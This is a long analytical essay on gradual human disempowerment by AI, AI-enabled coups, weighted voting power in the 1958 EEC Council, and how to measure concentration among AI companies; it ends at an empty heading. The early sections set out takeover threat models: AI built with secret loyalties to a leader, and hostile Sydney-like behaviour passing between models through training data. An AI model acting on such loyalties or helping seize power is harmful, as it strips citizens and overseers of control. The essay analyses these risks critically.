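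Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people fed, trained and reasonably willing, even when nobody in charge cares about those people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

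If AI does the work, institutions depend less on people. People's deliberate influence then weakens too, because a strike does little harm to a company that can run without the strikers. Institutions gradually turn to whatever else brings them money or keeps them in power, and when one does this, it is harder for the others not to. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps cannot feed themselves.

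*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. "Unintentional" describes the outcome well, but at most of the steps towards it someone is pursuing a goal.

### What companies and audiences want

Suppose an insurer employs 200 people to assess claims. A competitor replaces its own assessors with AI and cuts its premiums. The insurer's managers like their staff, but the company loses customers every month until they do the same. They foresee that the assessors will suffer, and may regret it. They probably don't consider that 200 people with less money to spend have less influence over what the economy produces.

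Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures to replace workers with AI. Employers must pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but face few such requirements for AI. Students may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to automate. The insurer would be more obviously acting in its own interest if it lobbied against a tax on automated work. AI companies already have a reason to oppose some regulation, since it could reduce their future profits.

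Companies have already handed some decisions about trading, logistics and product recommendations to software. The larger economic shift that Kulveit and colleagues describe is still conjecture. They report that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at about 60% for over a century and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Earlier machines did not push people out of the economy, because workers moved to tasks the machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it may be able to do nearly all cognitive tasks, including the ones displaced workers would move to.

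Good wages in the meantime would not refute their theory. In their simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Sharma and colleagues, who studied disempowerment in conversations with Claude, expect people to compete first with other people who use AI, and only later with AI working alone. An assessor who loses her job to a colleague with better software may therefore see her loss as ordinary competition. Both patterns make the theory hard to test while there is still time to act on it.

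In culture, the argument is that AI could remove a limit on the spread of harmful ideas. Until now, beliefs have spread only through people, so a belief that ruined every community that adopted it would tend to disappear. If AI systems write, select and read much of what circulates, such a belief could keep spreading despite the harm it does to people.

Kulveit and colleagues give an example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes gave moody, hostile replies and called itself Sydney. Users posted the exchanges, newspapers wrote about them, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of text could then make models from other companies behave like Sydney. Nobody had planned this, and the harm was small. The case shows that a pattern of behavior can pass from one AI system to another through human culture, but people did much of the spreading because they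 found Sydney interesting.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of the process, because people use the values they get from it to govern the economy and the state. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised political debate and shifted elections. The work it cites for this dates from 2014 and can show little about later elections.

Companies have a financial interest in selling AI companions, and people who love one have a reason to argue against the stigma attached to such relationships. These people want affection or respect, and need not want people in general to lose influence over their culture.

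### Governments that live on oil

The argument about the state is the easiest to work through. A finance minister who cares nothing for students would still build a $100 million technical college if she expected its graduates to pay an extra $150 million in taxes over their careers. If AI did most of the work they were training for, they might pay only an extra $20 million, and the state would lose $80 million on it. She would then rather spend the money on a power station for data centres.

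She gives the students' interests no weight in either case, but in the first she benefited from educating them. Her indifference harms them only once she stops needing their work, and even then she hasn't turned against them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, one that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing what its citizens earn. They argue that citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, while the ruler can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Resource-rich countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Some writers predict a similar "intelligence curse", in which governments and companies that earn their money from AI no longer gain by investing in people.

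*Position* (2026) uses the comparison with oil states to argue for taxing AI before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. It lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples where most citizens live in abject poverty. Oman's record is hard to reconcile with this. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had a similar resource income from 1995 to 2014, slightly above $8,000 per person. Each country had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most of its people remained very poor.

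Oil income alone therefore does not determine how a government treats its people. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend the money on welfare to prevent one, as Oman's did, while rulers who face no such threat can keep it for themselves and their friends.

This counts against a simple version of the argument, in which a government that does not need taxes neglects everybody. But it supports the broader claim that governments look after people they need something from, because Oman's sultan needed his subjects not to rebel even though he did not need their taxes.

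Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that need as well. Even a dictator has to find people to staff his police and army, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Automated surveillance could find the organisers before a crowd gathered, and armed machines would lack the personal ties that make soldiers refuse. Some officials would buy such systems to cut crime or keep up with a hostile country, and others because machines do not challenge their authority. The military motive already exists. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that the American government sees its AI industry as critical to military dominance, and that China spends heavily on AI research partly for military ends. A state that needs hardly any human soldiers or officials is still a projection.

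Norway challenges the comparison in another way. It found oil after decades of stable democracy, with little corruption and a capable civil service, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for democracies that adopt AI. But nobody has yet observed a democracy that could do without its citizens' work. Norway's government gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil, so it still has plenty of reason to educate future taxpayers.

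Taxing AI companies to pay everybody an income would help the insurer's former assessors make up for lost wages, but it would also make them depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would have to rely on the state to correct the economy just as their influence over the state was weakening. The insurer could also spend some of its higher profits on lobbying the government to keep the payments low.

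### Why would the owners let go?

Critics of this account argue that people as a whole would lose power only if AI systems disobeyed their owners. A shareholder with an obedient system can tell it to watch the company and vote out directors who neglect her interests, and it can warn her if she is about to lose control. If all AI systems are obedient, their owners keep power and everybody else loses it, which is a concentration of power in human hands.

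Kulveit and colleagues argue that each AI system can do its assigned job correctly while society drifts away from what people want. This can happen partly because AI systems often belong to institutions. An AI system that runs a tax office for the state may serve the office rather than the minister nominally in charge of it, much as British tax officials collect money in the King's name without letting him decide how to spend it.

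The comparison with kings has a weakness, because some of them lost power in ways closer to a violent takeover than to gradual disempowerment. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II fled when a rival landed with an army.

England's landed aristocracy is a better example, which Kulveit and colleagues take from Beren Millidge. Landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite their initial advantage. Owning the old sources of wealth did not guarantee them a share of the new ones. Owners of today's companies could lose power in the same way if AI created wealth outside those companies. But the aristocrats lost their power to other people, so the example does not show how humans could lose power altogether.

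The argument relies mainly on competition to explain why owners would give up control to AI. An owner who checks every important decision will be slower than one who lets AI decide, and may go out of business. She might also knowingly accept a bad bargain that keeps her rich for life but leaves AI in control of her company afterwards. If enough owners accepted such terms, the others would find it harder to refuse. This is possible, but it requires many powerful people to keep giving up control after good advisers have told them where it leads.

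The objection is therefore fairly strong against the claim that everyone would lose power, provided AI systems are reliably obedient. But a shop clerk who owns no shares would lose her influence whether a few owners control the economy or nobody does. Even if she owned some shares, she would be more vulnerable than she is now. If somebody stole her savings today, she could still live on her wages, but if she lived entirely on dividends, she could not recover from losing her shares.

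### Could people stop it in time?

Jedlička objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. He compares society to a bank whose customers hear a rumour that it will fail. They all withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if the rumour was false. People likewise act on what they think AI will do, and may strike, form a movement or elect a different government long before AI can replace them. He also cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

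This corrects an omission, because industrial workers were not passive as machines changed their lives. But Jedlička goes a little too far in calling the scenario technologically deterministic, because Kulveit and colleagues believe intervention is currently possible and recommend human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and more robust democratic processes.

But they doubt that limits on AI would hold for long. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it. A country that kept people in most jobs might also become poorer and weaker than one that did not. A treaty could help, but each government would have to trust the others to keep it.

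Jedlička's argument gives good reason to expect resistance but does not show that resistance would succeed. A strike might lead an employer to automate sooner. People have the most leverage while their employers and governments still need them, which is also when the danger is hardest to see. If wages rise before they collapse, as in the model, a party that campaigns against AI may look foolish during the years when it could achieve the most.

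Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break gradual disempowerment into stages. People hand important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence over their society, and finally lose every realistic way to get it back. Their disempowerment is permanent only at the last stage, and each stage needs its own evidence. A city that lets AI draft its building rules has handed over some work, but it has not lost control if its council can still read and repeal them.

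People have begun to hand decisions over to AI, and there are early signs that it influences what they believe, as in the conversations with Claude. The later parts of the scenario remain conjecture. The AI researcher Andrew Critch nevertheless estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, and he places most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. There is no record of similar cases that could support so precise a figure, so it is best read as an expression of how worried he is.

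### An old danger without its old limit

Gradual disempowerment by AI may be no more than ordinary structural change. Markets ruined weavers and companies lobbied governments long before AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines systemic risks as threats that "no single actor intended", and two of its examples, mass unemployment and the concentration of power, are much older than computers. The housing market also harmed Sandy without anyone intending it.

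Gradual disempowerment would, for the first time, remove a limit on how badly institutions can treat people. Even the cruellest governments have needed farmers to grow food and soldiers to carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet their basic needs. A society that ran on AI would not depend on people in this way, so it could go on failing to meet those needs indefinitely.

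The conclusion therefore depends on how completely AI replaces people. If AI took over office work but people still had to repair the power lines, the repair crews could stop the data centres by going on strike. They might use that bargaining power to protect others, as miners' unions sometimes did, or only to benefit themselves. The scenario becomes distinctly new when AI can replace the repair crews too, which would require robots as well as better software.

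### When somebody does want power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how someone could deliberately use AI to seize power. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs help from soldiers and officials, and many of them may refuse. A president with AI systems that obeyed only him would not need their consent. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into military systems, or keep the most capable models for himself and use them to plan a takeover. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

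Unlike in the insurer story, someone here intends to rule. The "intelligence curse" lies between the two cases. The powerful people in it want revenue and want to keep their position. They neglect the public because they no longer gain anything from it, and they need not plan to take anything from anyone.

A coup is harder to distinguish from gradual disempowerment when one looks at how the plotter gets his chance. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers at an AI company want their new system to refuse unethical orders, but managers reject the idea because it would slow down work. In another, generals who fear a rival country rush to buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. Leaders have reasons to want loyal machines "quite apart from any intentions" to seize power later. A coup could therefore depend on decisions that people made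 years earlier to save time or get ahead of a rival.

We can tell the two dangers apart by imagining someone else in the job. If the president with the robot army is succeeded by someone who is happy to leave office, there is no coup, though citizens are still in the position of the blacksmith with the kind owner. Kinder managers at the insurer would face the same competitor and probably dismiss the same 200 people.

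The remedies differ for the same reason. Forethought recommends checking AI systems for secret loyalties, requiring them to obey the law and buying military AI from several suppliers. These measures could stop someone plotting to seize power, but they would not stop thousands of companies from lawfully replacing their staff with AI. Keeping human soldiers and police would help against both dangers. They could refuse an ambitious president's illegal order, and even a government without such ambitions would have to avoid angering their families.

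## Luxembourg's vote in the Council of Ministers, 1958

The insurer's assessors would lose their influence gradually, as companies and governments stopped needing them. Luxembourg had a seat and a vote in the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, but under one of the EEC's voting rules it had no influence from the start.

Six countries founded the European Economic Community by signing the Treaty of Rome in 1957. Their ministers met in the Council of Ministers, where many decisions needed a "qualified majority" of weighted votes. West Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, passed if it got 12 of the 17 votes.

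Luxembourg seemed to benefit from the allocation of votes. It had one vote for its 310,000 people, while West Germany had one for every 13.6 million (Leech, 2003, *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*).

### Why the other five never cast eleven votes

Luxembourg's vote could decide the result only if the other five states had cast exactly 11 votes in favour. With fewer than 11, the proposal failed even if Luxembourg supported it, and with 12 or more it passed without Luxembourg's support. But each of the other five states had an even number of votes, so their total could never be 11.

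Luxembourg's one vote could never decide the result under the treaty's threshold of 12 votes. If the threshold had been 11 or 13, Luxembourg would have been decisive as often as Belgium, which had two votes. At 11, for example, it would have decided the result whenever exactly two large states and only one of Belgium and the Netherlands were in favour.

Leech found similar cases in the International Monetary Fund, where groups of countries share a seat on the executive board. In one group, Spain had 30,739 votes, Venezuela 26,841 and Mexico 26,108, while five Central American countries had 9,301 between them. If the group decides by simple majority, any two of the three large members can win together, but one large member can't win even with all five small ones. The three large members therefore have equal power, and the small ones have none.

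### Counting decisive votes

The Penrose-Banzhaf index measures how often a voter can change the result by changing its vote. Lionel Penrose proposed the idea in 1946, and the American jurist John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. Each of the other five states can vote yes or no, so there are 32 combinations of their votes to check.

Germany is decisive when the others have cast at least 8 votes in favour but fewer than 12. Leaving Luxembourg aside, this happens in five combinations:

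- France and Italy are in favour (8 votes).
- France and Italy are in favour with either Belgium or the Netherlands (10 votes, two combinations).
- Either France or Italy is in favour with both Belgium and the Netherlands (8 votes, two combinations).

Luxembourg can vote either way in each of them, which makes ten decisive combinations. France and Italy also have ten each. Belgium is decisive when the others have cast 10 or 11 votes in favour, which requires the Netherlands and exactly two of the three large states to vote in favour. There are three such pairs of large states, and Luxembourg can again vote either way, so Belgium has six decisive combinations. The Netherlands also has six and Luxembourg has none, for a total of 42.

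Penrose's measure, often written ψ, divides a state's count by all the combinations of the other n − 1 voters:

ψ = decisive combinations / 2^(n − 1)

This gives 10/32, or about 0.31, for Germany. Banzhaf's version divides by the total of 42 instead, so that the members' shares add up to 100%.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. To calculate it, one can imagine the six states joining a proposal's supporters one at a time, in each of the 720 possible orders. The state that brings the total to 12 votes gets the credit for that order. A given set of s states joins before Germany, and the rest after it, in s! × (5 − s)! orders. Adding these up for Germany's ten decisive combinations gives 168 orders. Belgium gets the credit in 108 orders, and Luxembourg in none.

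| Each state | Votes | Share of votes | Decisive combinations | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

For the large states, the share of votes is close to the share of power on either index. It understates the power of Belgium and the Netherlands and overstates that of Luxembourg, which is zero on both.

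The two indices give similar figures here but measure different things. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) explains that Penrose measured influence over whether a proposal passes, whereas Shapley and Shubik estimated a voter's share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most votes have no such prize. If the Council sets a grain price, that price applies to every member, including those that voted against it. Penrose's measure therefore suits the Council better.

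### Other rules, and how the Council really decided

Mayer (2018) argues in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* that the country lacked voting power under only one of the treaty's rules, though textbooks often cite it as a voter without power. When the Council decided without a Commission proposal, a qualified majority required 12 votes from at least four states. Germany, France and Italy together had 12 votes, so Luxembourg could be the fourth state. Some decisions needed only a simple majority of the members, and others needed unanimity.

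Counting the decisive combinations under each rule, again out of 32, gives:

| Rule | Germany | Belgium | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 votes | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 votes from at least four states | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Four of the six states | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four-state condition helped Luxembourg only slightly. With 5.9% of the votes, it had 1/42, or 2.4%, of the power on the Banzhaf index.

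The Council also seldom used qualified majorities in these years. Felsenthal and Machover write in *Enlargement of the EU and Weighted Voting in its Council of Ministers* that the treaty ruled them out until 1966. This may be slightly too strong, since Article 7 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* lets the Council adopt by qualified majority rules against discrimination, and mentions no waiting period. From 1 January 1966, according to *Spanning the River*, the Council was to decide vital matters such as grain prices and trade agreements by majority.

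France boycotted the Council in 1965, partly over farm prices and the budget. The crisis ended in January 1966 with the Luxembourg Compromise, under which members would keep negotiating if a decision threatened a country's vital interests. In effect, this gave each state an informal veto. Pierre Werner, Luxembourg's prime minister, chaired the meetings and proposed the compromise. He therefore had considerable influence over how the Council would vote, even though his country's own vote could have no effect on the outcome.

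Felsenthal and Machover say that the Council rarely took qualified majority votes between 1966 and 1972. Such votes remained uncommon long afterwards. Koenig and Braeuninger (1998) report that the Council adopted 40 proposals by qualified majority in 1986, three times as many as in 1985. Luxembourg had no power under the 12-vote rule, but this probably affected few decisions.

### Did the drafters notice?

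Felsenthal and Machover call the 1958 weights "a bit of a blunder". They infer this from the numbers and do not cite records of the negotiations. Mayer suggests that Luxembourg may instead have accepted the rule because it expected to act together with Belgium and the Netherlands. The three countries already had a customs agreement, and the treaty explicitly allowed for their union.

Later history makes it more likely that the 1958 weighting was a blunder. In 1981 Luxembourg had two votes, while Denmark and Ireland had three each, presumably because they had many times its population. Yet exchanging Luxembourg's two votes for either country's three would not have changed the result of any possible vote. The drafters had again given states different numbers of votes but, apparently without realising it, the same power. Hosli and Machover conclude in *The Nice Treaty and Voting Rules in the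 Council* that most of the officials who negotiated new weights in 2000 did not know that academic work on voting power existed.

Scholars were also slow to notice. Leech credits Steven Brams and Paul Affuso with first pointing out Luxembourg's position in 1985. Mayer also cites a 1976 paper of theirs, but that appeared after the rule had lapsed. When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, Luxembourg got two votes out of 58. Its share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but its power (ψ) rose from zero to about 0.02.

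Neither explanation implies that the other five states wanted to make Luxembourg powerless. Sandy's housing shortage also came about without such a wish. But the six governments chose the threshold of 12 votes and could have worked out its effect on Luxembourg by simple arithmetic, whereas nobody chose the overall level of rents in Sandy's city.

### Are all combinations equally likely?

The most common criticism of these indices is that they treat governments as if they voted at random. Axel Moberg, a Swedish official who took part in the 2000 negotiations, objected that states have stable interests, so most of the combinations the indices count rarely happen. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis made much the same complaint.

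It matters a good deal for some states. If France and Germany always vote together, Belgium is decisive in 2 of the 16 remaining combinations, so its ψ falls from 0.19 to 0.13. Italy's rises from 0.31 to 0.38, because France and Germany need Italy's votes more often. Luxembourg's stays at zero because the other five states can never cast exactly 11 votes, however likely each combination is. The criticism therefore does not affect the most striking result.

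Defenders of the indices reply that an index measures only the power a state gets from the voting rule. Hosli and Machover compare this to equality before the law, which does not guarantee that everybody wins the same number of cases. They add that nobody can predict what the Council will discuss in twenty years, and that countries which agree about olive oil may disagree about deep-sea fishing. Leech argues that we can count the combinations of votes without assuming anything about probability, because each state has the right to vote either way. These are good reasons to use an index when designing a voting rule, but weaker reasons to treat Belgium's 14.3% as a description of its influence in, say, 1968.

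To add some of the missing politics, Mayer supposes that the Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) first vote among themselves, then cast all five of their votes for whatever at least two of them want. Luxembourg's ψ then rises from zero to 0.19, the same as Belgium's. Belgium's own ψ does not fall, but its Shapley-Shubik index drops from 15% to 10%, because that index divides a fixed total among the members. The example shows how much an alliance could have helped Luxembourg, but it isn't evidence that the three countries voted this way.

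Mayer also calculates an index based on which states can talk to one another, and it gives Luxembourg about 10%. That figure is less informative because, if every state can talk to every other, the index gives some power even to a state whose vote never matters, unless one member can decide everything alone.

### Who writes the proposal?

The indices cover only the final vote on a finished proposal, so they leave out the power to decide what the Council votes on. The Commission had that power whenever the 12-vote rule applied. Felsenthal and Machover answer that one can treat the Commission as an extra voter whose approval every proposal needs. This leaves the states' relative power unchanged on the Banzhaf index, but not on the Shapley-Shubik index.

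But their answer doesn't cover bargaining over the text. Mayer notes that the Council needed unanimity to amend a Commission proposal. If the Commission wrote a proposal that suited Luxembourg, the other five could pass or reject it, but not change it without Luxembourg's consent. Luxembourg could also propose compromises, as Werner did in 1966. A state may affect a decision in this way even if its vote on the final text cannot matter.

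### Winning without power

If all 64 combinations of the six states' votes are equally likely, Luxembourg gets the result it voted for in 32 of them, compared with 38 for Belgium and 42 for Germany. Someone who judged power by success would conclude that Luxembourg had about three quarters as much power as Germany.

Penrose avoided this mistake by subtracting the successes that a powerless voter would have anyway. If r is the proportion of combinations in which a voter gets its way, then:

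ψ = 2r − 1

If every member voted at random, Luxembourg would get the outcome it voted for half the time (r = 1/2), but its vote would never change the result (ψ = 0). ψ therefore excludes the luck that comes from random voting, but it does not measure how often a real government was lucky in Barry's sense, getting what it wanted because others happened to agree with it.

### What the index says about domination

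Republicans want to know whether people can stop a decision that affects them, and a single figure for voting power can hide this. Under unanimity, each state has a ψ of only 1/32, the lowest positive figure in the table of rules, even though it can block any proposal. Coleman therefore separated the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. By changing its vote under unanimity, a state could have stopped every proposal that passed but could have secured the passage of only 1 in 63 of those that failed.

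Under the 12-vote rule, a proposal passes in 14 of the 64 possible combinations of votes. Germany could have blocked it in ten of these and Belgium in six, but Luxembourg in none, so Luxembourg's vote gave it no check on what the others adopted. This is evidence of exposure to uncontrolled power, but it does not establish domination. Luxembourg had other protections, including the veto before 1966 and an informal veto afterwards. On Pettit's view, the other five could also dominate Luxembourg as a group only if they were an agent, or a team ready to act together. A voting index cannot show whether they were. It also doesn't measure how important a decision is, since it gives the same figure for a vote on grain prices as for one on the date of the next meeting.

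A high index does not rule out domination either. Suppose three councillors have one vote each, and two belong to a party that has agreed to always vote against the third. All three have a ψ of 1/2, because the rule treats them alike. But the third never decides anything, and the other two can do as they like with her district's roads and schools.

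## Measuring concentration among AI companies

The Treaty of Rome listed each state's votes and the number needed to win, so anybody could calculate how often Luxembourg would decide the result. The AI industry has no equivalent rules, so anyone assessing whether a few companies hold too much power has to define concentrated power before choosing what to count.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt Weber's definition of power, describing it as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". They call concentration extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group acquire enough power, that actor or group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result.

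Suppose one company's AI runs the payrolls and hospitals of most countries. Every spring the company changes its system to save money, and thousands of clinics that can't adapt have to close. It never checks what happened to them. The company secures an outcome it favours, lower costs, so it has power in Stead and Hobbs's sense. It is less clear whether the company "uses" that power to disempower people. They write that an actor must exercise its power in a way that disempowers others, which could require intent or only that effect. Their examples support the broader reading, because they include workers losing their wages to AI on a large scale, which employers can cause without wanting anyone to lose influence. The indifferent company therefore counts as using its power to disempower people. If it had the same hold over the clinics but never made a harmful change, it would not count, and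 neither would the blacksmith's kind owner.

In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar worries that a small number of people could make all the important decisions about the future without effective oversight. Her concern applies whatever those people want, because she thinks that even under a benevolent dictator most people would lose any meaningful say in decisions that shape their lives. She also gives a reason to expect completely secure rulers to be indifferent to others. They would no longer need to repress anyone to stay in power, but they would have no incentive to look after other people's interests once these became inconvenient.

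This is close to the republican idea of uncontrolled power, but Hadshar's threshold is very high. A coup in a single powerful country might not meet it, since no institution today makes all the important decisions. Her article also covers only human power holders, though she acknowledges that many scenarios would involve power passing to both people and AI systems. OpenAI's ability to expose outsiders to its tests falls far below her threshold, so assessing today's industry requires a measure that can detect smaller concentrations of power.

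### Squaring the shares

The usual measure of concentration in a market is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, one squares each company's percentage share and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four companies with 25% each give an HHI of 2,500. If one company has 70% and three others have 10% each, the HHI is 5,200, because the index squares each share, which gives large shares extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is four in the first market and about two in the second.

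Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading AI developers were using in December 2025. Epoch, a research institute, converts different chips into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Capacity in H100 equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
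| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

The squares add up to an HHI of about 2,219, equivalent to four and a half equal companies. Any five companies would score at least 2,000, so most of the result comes from the decision to count five rather than from the industry itself. The estimates are also rough. Google DeepMind may have used between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100 equivalents, and the higher figure would raise the index to about 2,450.

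The result is very different if one counts all the world's AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, so the total is around 20 million. The five developers together used about 31% of that and would contribute only 208 points to a worldwide index. Epoch AI concludes that most AI computing capacity probably does not go to the leading developers. Much of it goes to tasks such as choosing advertisements and ranking posts.

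Concentration can also be measured by who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google's 25% share adds 625 points to the HHI. The other four own 46% between them, which adds at least 529 points (the total if their shares are equal). Together the five contribute at least 1,154 points, and smaller owners add a little more.

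Stead and Hobbs say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of this capacity. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, because it would leave Meta and Oracle with about 4% between them, but Meta's AI laboratory alone was using about 5%.

### Visits, clicks and users

Concentration can also be measured by chatbot use rather than chip ownership. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) reports estimates by the web-traffic company Similarweb of visits to seven chatbots' websites. In October 2026, ChatGPT had 56.6% of the visits, Google's Gemini 24.7% and Anthropic's Claude 11.7%. The HHI for all seven is about 3,968. Momentic is a marketing agency, but its numbers roughly match those in Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), which puts ChatGPT at around 53% and Gemini above a quarter.

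Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) counts the clicks that chatbots send to other websites. In April 2026, 76.85% of those clicks came from ChatGPT and 9% from Gemini, which gives an HHI of about 6,068. Similarweb's visit counts for the same month give about 3,839. Statcounter leaves out Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, because Grok does not identify itself to the sites it sends people to.

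| What is counted | Date | HHI | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity used by five developers | December 2025 | 2,219 | Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity owned worldwide, five largest owners only | End of 2025 | at least 1,154 | Epoch AI |
| Clicks from six chatbots to other websites | April 2026 | 6,068 | Statcounter |
| Visits to seven chatbot websites | April 2026 | 3,839 | Momentic |
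| Visits to seven chatbot websites | October 2026 | 3,968 | Momentic |

Fortune (2026) reports figures from the data company Apptopia that put ChatGPT's share of the phone app market at 45.3% in early 2026. Its share of web visits that January was higher, at 64.5%. Web visits especially understate the use of Microsoft's Copilot, which people mostly use inside Windows and Office.

Which of these bases to use depends on who might be subject to the companies' power. A newspaper that relies on chatbots to send it readers is exposed to whoever controls the clicks, so 6,068 describes its position best. For someone choosing a chatbot, shares of visits or users are more relevant. A start-up that needs to rent thousands of chips has to deal with their owners, so the relevant base is chip ownership.

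The HHI also depends on which competitors one includes. Among the seven chatbots, DeepSeek has 73.2% of the visits from China, so the HHI there is about 5,700. But Momentic leaves out Chinese assistants such as Doubao, which are larger there, so that figure is almost useless for measuring concentration in the Chinese market. The index also measures how unequal the shares are without identifying who holds them. In Italy it is 3,964, almost the same as for the whole world, although Gemini narrowly leads ChatGPT there.

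### When a merger looks illegal

American competition agencies use the HHI to decide which mergers to challenge. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), their 2010 guidelines presumed that a merger of competitors was illegal if it raised the index by more than 200 points and left it above 2,500. The 2023 guidelines lowered these figures to 100 and 1,800. The new guidelines also presume that a merger is illegal if the merged company has more than 30% of the market and the index rises by more than 100. As JD Supra points out, a company with 28% could therefore trigger this presumption by buying one with 2.1%. That purchase would raise the index by 2 × 28 × 2.1, or about 118 points.

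The 2023 thresholds still appear to apply. The Federal Trade Commission kept them after the change of president in 2025, and Quillian and Nabili (2025) were still analysing how courts treat them that October. The guidelines do not bind courts. Some judges read the main merger statute as chiefly protecting economic welfare, and the Congressional Research Service was unsure whether they would follow the agencies in treating market structure as important in itself.

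If Anthropic wanted to merge with SpaceXAI, lawyers would spend much of the case arguing about how to define the market. If the market were the computing capacity of the five developers, the merger would raise the HHI by about 390 points to 2,609, and the agencies would presume it illegal. If it were visits to chatbot websites, where Claude has 11.7% and Grok has 1.9%, the merger would add only 44 points. The agencies would not presume it illegal, even though that market is already much more concentrated.

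Merger thresholds also apply only when companies combine. They would not cover a company that reached 90% of the market by building a better chatbot, however much power it gained over its users.

### Rivals with the same owners

The HHI treats companies as independent rivals, but the same investors may own several of them. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop (2000) proposed a modified index, often called the MHHI, to allow for this. It adds a term for each way of pairing a company j with a different company k:

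MHHI = HHI + sum of (wⱼₖ × sⱼ × sₖ)

The weight wⱼₖ is the importance that company j's managers are assumed to give to company k's profits, relative to company j's own. It is 0 if no owner of j has a stake in k. If two funds each own half of both companies, the weight is 1, because the owners gain as much from a dollar of profit in either one. If those two companies are also equal in size, the ordinary HHI is 5,000. Shared ownership adds 50 × 50 twice, once for each company's weight on the other, which brings the MHHI to 10,000, the score of a monopoly.

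The weight depends on an assumption about who controls a company. In the usual version, each investor has as much control as its share of the votes:

wⱼₖ = (sum over investors of votes in j × stake in k) / (sum over investors of votes in j × stake in j)

Suppose a fund owns 10% of each of two equal companies, and a different founder owns the other 90% of each. The weight is 0.01/0.82, or about 0.012, and the fund's stakes add only 61 points. Now suppose the other 90% belongs to thousands of small shareholders, none of whom owns shares in both companies. The squares of their stakes add up to almost nothing, so the weight is close to 1 and the MHHI is close to 10,000. The formula then treats the fund as if it ran both companies, even though the owners of 90% of each company want it to beat the other. This may exaggerate the fund's power, even if small shareholders rarely vote.

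### Did shared owners raise air fares?

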